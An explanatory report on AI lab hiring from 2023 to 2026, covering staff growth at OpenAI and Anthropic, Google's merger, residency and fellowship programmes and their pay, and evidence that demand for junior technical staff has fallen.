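Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. A student who began a doctorate at Berkeley in autumn 2020, before the company existed, could have graduated in 2026, when it had thousands of staff. The labs' placements also changed over those years, though not always because of the boom.

### Staff numbers

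| When | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| Late 2024 | More than 1,700 | About 940 |
| September 2025 | Thousands | Thousands |
| 2026 | Plan for 8,000 by the end of the year | About 5,300 on September 30 |

The 2023 figures come from The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and OpenAI's 2024 figure comes from the New York Times. Anthropic's later counts come from its stock market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks the industry, gave no exact numbers for September 2025 but noted that both companies were still well behind Google DeepMind. OpenAI's plan to roughly double the company in 2026 comes from a weaker source, ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per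 employee*. There is no exact count for 2022, but OpenAI's announcement of the Residency implied at least 120 or so technical staff shortly before the first group started that April.

These counts are approximate. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* notes that market research firms often give higher numbers than the press, for unknown reasons. Comparisons with Google are also rough because, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

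Research jobs probably grew more slowly than total staff. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) counted the labs' open jobs in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the listings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share for sales and related work had risen within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 listings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 listings, roughly 50 of them in research. One listing can lead to ten hires or none, so this is only a rough guide to how many researchers OpenAI wanted.

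Safety teams did not all grow with their companies. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that same month that the number of people there working on the safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI's total staff had more than doubled since early 2023. A student hoping to join a safety team could therefore have found fewer openings there, even though the company was hiring quickly.

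### Google's slowdown and merger

Google was cutting back as the boom began. In July 2022 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that hiring would slow for the rest of the year, and in January 2023 the company announced about 12,000 job cuts. Google's parent, Alphabet, had 4% fewer employees at the end of 2023 than a year earlier, while OpenAI doubled in size that year and Anthropic more than tripled.

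In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Before then, people could apply to each group separately. Stanislav Fort, for example, was a resident at Brain and an intern at DeepMind. Today one student researcher application covers Google DeepMind and Google's other research teams, so a student rejected by one group has a less independent second chance at the company.

Google has published no intern counts for its AI teams since 2017, so it is unclear whether the slowdown or the merger reduced the number of student posts. Google still advertises both the summer internship and the student researcher post. The end of the residency cannot easily be explained by the slowdown, which began almost three years after Google's last known plans for the program, from October 2019.

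### When the programmes opened and closed

| Date | Programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Google Brain Residency | First residents start a 12-month programme |
| Summer 2018 | OpenAI Fellows | First class starts |
| Summer 2019 | OpenAI internship | Trial for students within a year of starting work |
| October 2019 | Google AI Residency | Option to extend to 18 months; no later announcement known |
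| April 2022 | OpenAI Residency | First six-month group; replaces Fellows and Scholars |
| April 2023 | Google student posts | Brain and DeepMind merge |
| December 2023 | OpenAI Superalignment fellowship | One-year grants for graduate students; no second round known |
| March 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | First group starts a six-month pilot |
| October 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | Two months, with a possible four more |
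| April 2026 | Anthropic Fellows | New tracks in engineering, reinforcement learning and economics |
| May 2026 | Anthropic Fellows | Four months |
| June 2026 | Anthropic STEM Fellows | Three months in the San Francisco office |
| July 2026 | Google student researcher posts | Autumn advertisement rules out a direct move to a permanent job |
| September 2026 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Pilot of almost five months starts |
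| November 2026 | Anthropic Residency for senior people | Applications close for posts of six weeks to six months |

Year-long general residencies have largely disappeared from the labs, but the boom probably wasn't the cause. Google's already seemed inactive before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI's Fellows programme already lasted six months in 2019, and its Residency kept that length. Anthropic's fellowship did get shorter during the boom, from six months to four, but it was never a general residency.

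Long placements have also reappeared outside the labs. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS now offers a residency of six to 24 months at $155,000 to $285,000 a year. MATS takes up to 30 residents a year and expects them to pursue their own research agendas in AI safety. Someone who has just finished an alignment thesis at Berkeley could be a good candidate, but the physicists and musicians who joined Google Brain in 2016 probably would not be.

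The dates suggest that the labs' safety fellowships for people outside their payroll came late in the boom. OpenAI first offered students money for alignment research at the end of 2023, Anthropic's fellows started in 2025, and OpenAI's Safety Fellowship began in 2026. By then, MATS was already pairing newcomers with safety researchers, and Anthropic had already worked with outside collaborators. The labs mainly added money to this existing arrangement and, at Anthropic, a closer link to hiring.

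The labs apparently hired some well-known students without a trial placement both before and during the boom. Rohin Shah, for example, joined DeepMind after finishing at Berkeley in 2020 and has no known earlier placement there. The boom seems to have opened this route to more people, and by 2026 OpenAI was advertising permanent research jobs even to undergraduates. The labs do not publish how many doctoral students they hire directly, so outsiders cannot measure the change.

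Fellowship placements account for only a small part of Anthropic's growth. If 35% of about 200 fellows joined, that would be about 70 people, or less than 2% of the roughly 4,400 staff the company added between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Most of those new staff were not researchers. The fellowship matters far more to Alignment Science, where it and similar programmes supplied most of the recent hires. OpenAI's Residency has shrunk relative to the company. Its roughly 30 places equalled about 4% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023, but would be under 1% of 4,000 staff, the number implied by the company's plan to double to 8,000.

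### The bidding for researchers

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers away from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home. Lazarus reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of more than $100 million, and that pay for the most sought-after researchers could exceed $300 million over four years. Most recruits may have received less. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, publicly denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

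The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, who had left a doctoral program at the University of Washington, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted one of about $250 million. He had also co-founded a company by then, so he was not a typical student.

The table below converts placement pay to annual rates and compares it with Fortune's figure of about $40,000 for a doctoral stipend.

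| Position | Annual rate | Multiple of the stipend |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $40,000 | 1 |
| MATS fellow, 2026 | $65,000 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic safety fellow, 2025 | $109,000 | 2.7 |
| Google doctoral intern, 2027 | $118,000–157,000 | 3–4 |
| Anthropic safety fellow, 2026 | $200,000 | 5 |
| OpenAI resident, 2025 | $210,000 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI early-career researcher, 2026 | $295,000 | 7.4 |
| Anthropic senior resident, 2026 | $350,000–500,000 | 9–13 |
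| Reported top package at Meta, 2025 | $75 million | 1,900 |

Stipends at Berkeley and Stanford vary, but even with a stipend of $60,000, a student would earn less than a third of an Anthropic fellow's pay at an annual rate. Annual rates overstate what fellows receive, though, because the pay lasts only four months.

Anthropic's weekly stipend for safety fellows rose by 83% between 2025 and 2026, while OpenAI's pay for residents rose by less than 5%. But OpenAI also started offering residents equity, which could be worth much more than the rise in salary.

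Competition among the labs has not made places easier to get for people without a reputation in the field. cleverhack cites a roadmap from May 2026 that put the acceptance rate for Anthropic's fellowship at about 1.6%, from more than 2,000 applications, and the rate for other selective full-time programmes at 3–10%. The fellowship's rate is close to the 1.2% that Google admitted to the first Brain Residency ten years earlier. Lazarus cites estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can push forward the most advanced language models. The companies were bidding for these people, who do not yet include most doctoral students.

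### Reasons to use a trial, and to skip it

A trial looks cheap to a lab compared with these bids. One year of a $300 million, four-year pay package would fund about 600 Anthropic fellowships, at roughly $125,000 each including research costs. A lab that needs an experienced person to lead the training of its next model cannot use 600 newcomers instead. But a lab that wants to find good researchers before its competitors do can afford to try many people and hire only some of them.

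Labs may also hope that people they train will be harder to poach. Lazarus suggests that OpenAI uses its Residency to build a loyal staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." There is little public evidence on whether former residents stay longer than other employees. Every resident who received an offer accepted it, but this shows only that they wanted to join.

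A student who can get a permanent job has good financial reasons to take it immediately. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff in the first half of 2026. Even divided among the 5,300 people it had by September, that comes to almost $1.2 million per person a year. Much of this was stock, and a few large awards may have pulled up the average, so a new researcher would probably get less. Anthropic's fellows, whom another company employs, receive a stipend instead. A student who first spends four months as a fellow therefore gives up some pay and risks getting no offer at the end.

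A trial still makes sense for a student with little relevant work to show. A Stanford student who has written three papers on computer graphics and wants to move into interpretability may not get an interview for a permanent job in AI safety, but a good fellowship project could help them get one. A trial also lets students find out whether they like working on a lab's problems before they leave the university, which matters most to those with a year or two of their degree left.

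### Has demand for junior people fallen?

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's staff, reports that by August 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were working about six hours for every hour worked by employees. It also reports that the junior share of technical hiring had declined and that hiring managers increasingly stressed autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan.

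According to the study's main numbers, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), junior people fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%. Job ads for junior posts have dropped especially sharply since December 2025.

These figures are shares, so the number of juniors may have changed differently. Token Runner also reports that Anthropic tripled in size and was still hiring more technical people than before. If its technical departments also tripled, Anthropic ended the period with about twice as many junior technical employees as at the start. New hiring is a better measure of current demand. The junior share of hires fell by two thirds, so Anthropic hired fewer juniors than before unless its total technical hiring at least tripled.

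In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its new Residency, which it describes as a version of the fellowship adapted for established technical leaders.

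AI may not be the only cause. A small company that becomes rich and famous can attract senior people who would not have joined earlier, and that alone would lower the junior share. Outside researchers have also questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The study came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when evidence that its products make staff more productive was especially useful to the company.

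Data from other companies suggest that junior hiring started to weaken before AI agents became common. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that the share of new graduates getting jobs at seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, had fallen by more than half since 2022. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, only in early 2025, so agents cannot have caused most of that decline. Slower hiring after the pandemic, including at Google, probably explains more of it.

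The evidence from the wider economy is weaker. TechInformed describes a March 2026 working paper by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two Anthropic economists who also worked on the company's staffing study. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 for those jobs. Many doctoral students are older than that when they graduate.

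None of these studies counts placements. Anthropic's fellowship grew quickly while the junior share of its hiring fell. OpenAI's intake of residents held steady in 2024 and 2025, and Google's recent numbers are unknown. The available data therefore point to weaker demand for junior employees, but not for interns, residents and fellows.

Both trends could have the same cause. A lab that has become more cautious about hiring people with little experience may want more of them to prove themselves in a fellowship first. Anthropic may also have expanded the programme simply because it had more money and mentors. Its staffing study does not show which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, which researchers could use to track junior posts at both labs.

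New PhDs may be less exposed to this change than software engineers straight out of university, because a doctorate gives them several years of practice in choosing research questions. But Anthropic's fellowship does not select mainly for that skill. In September 2026, USC Viterbi still listed strong Python programming as the main technical requirement for the fellowship's January 2027 cohort, although AI now writes much of the code at the labs.
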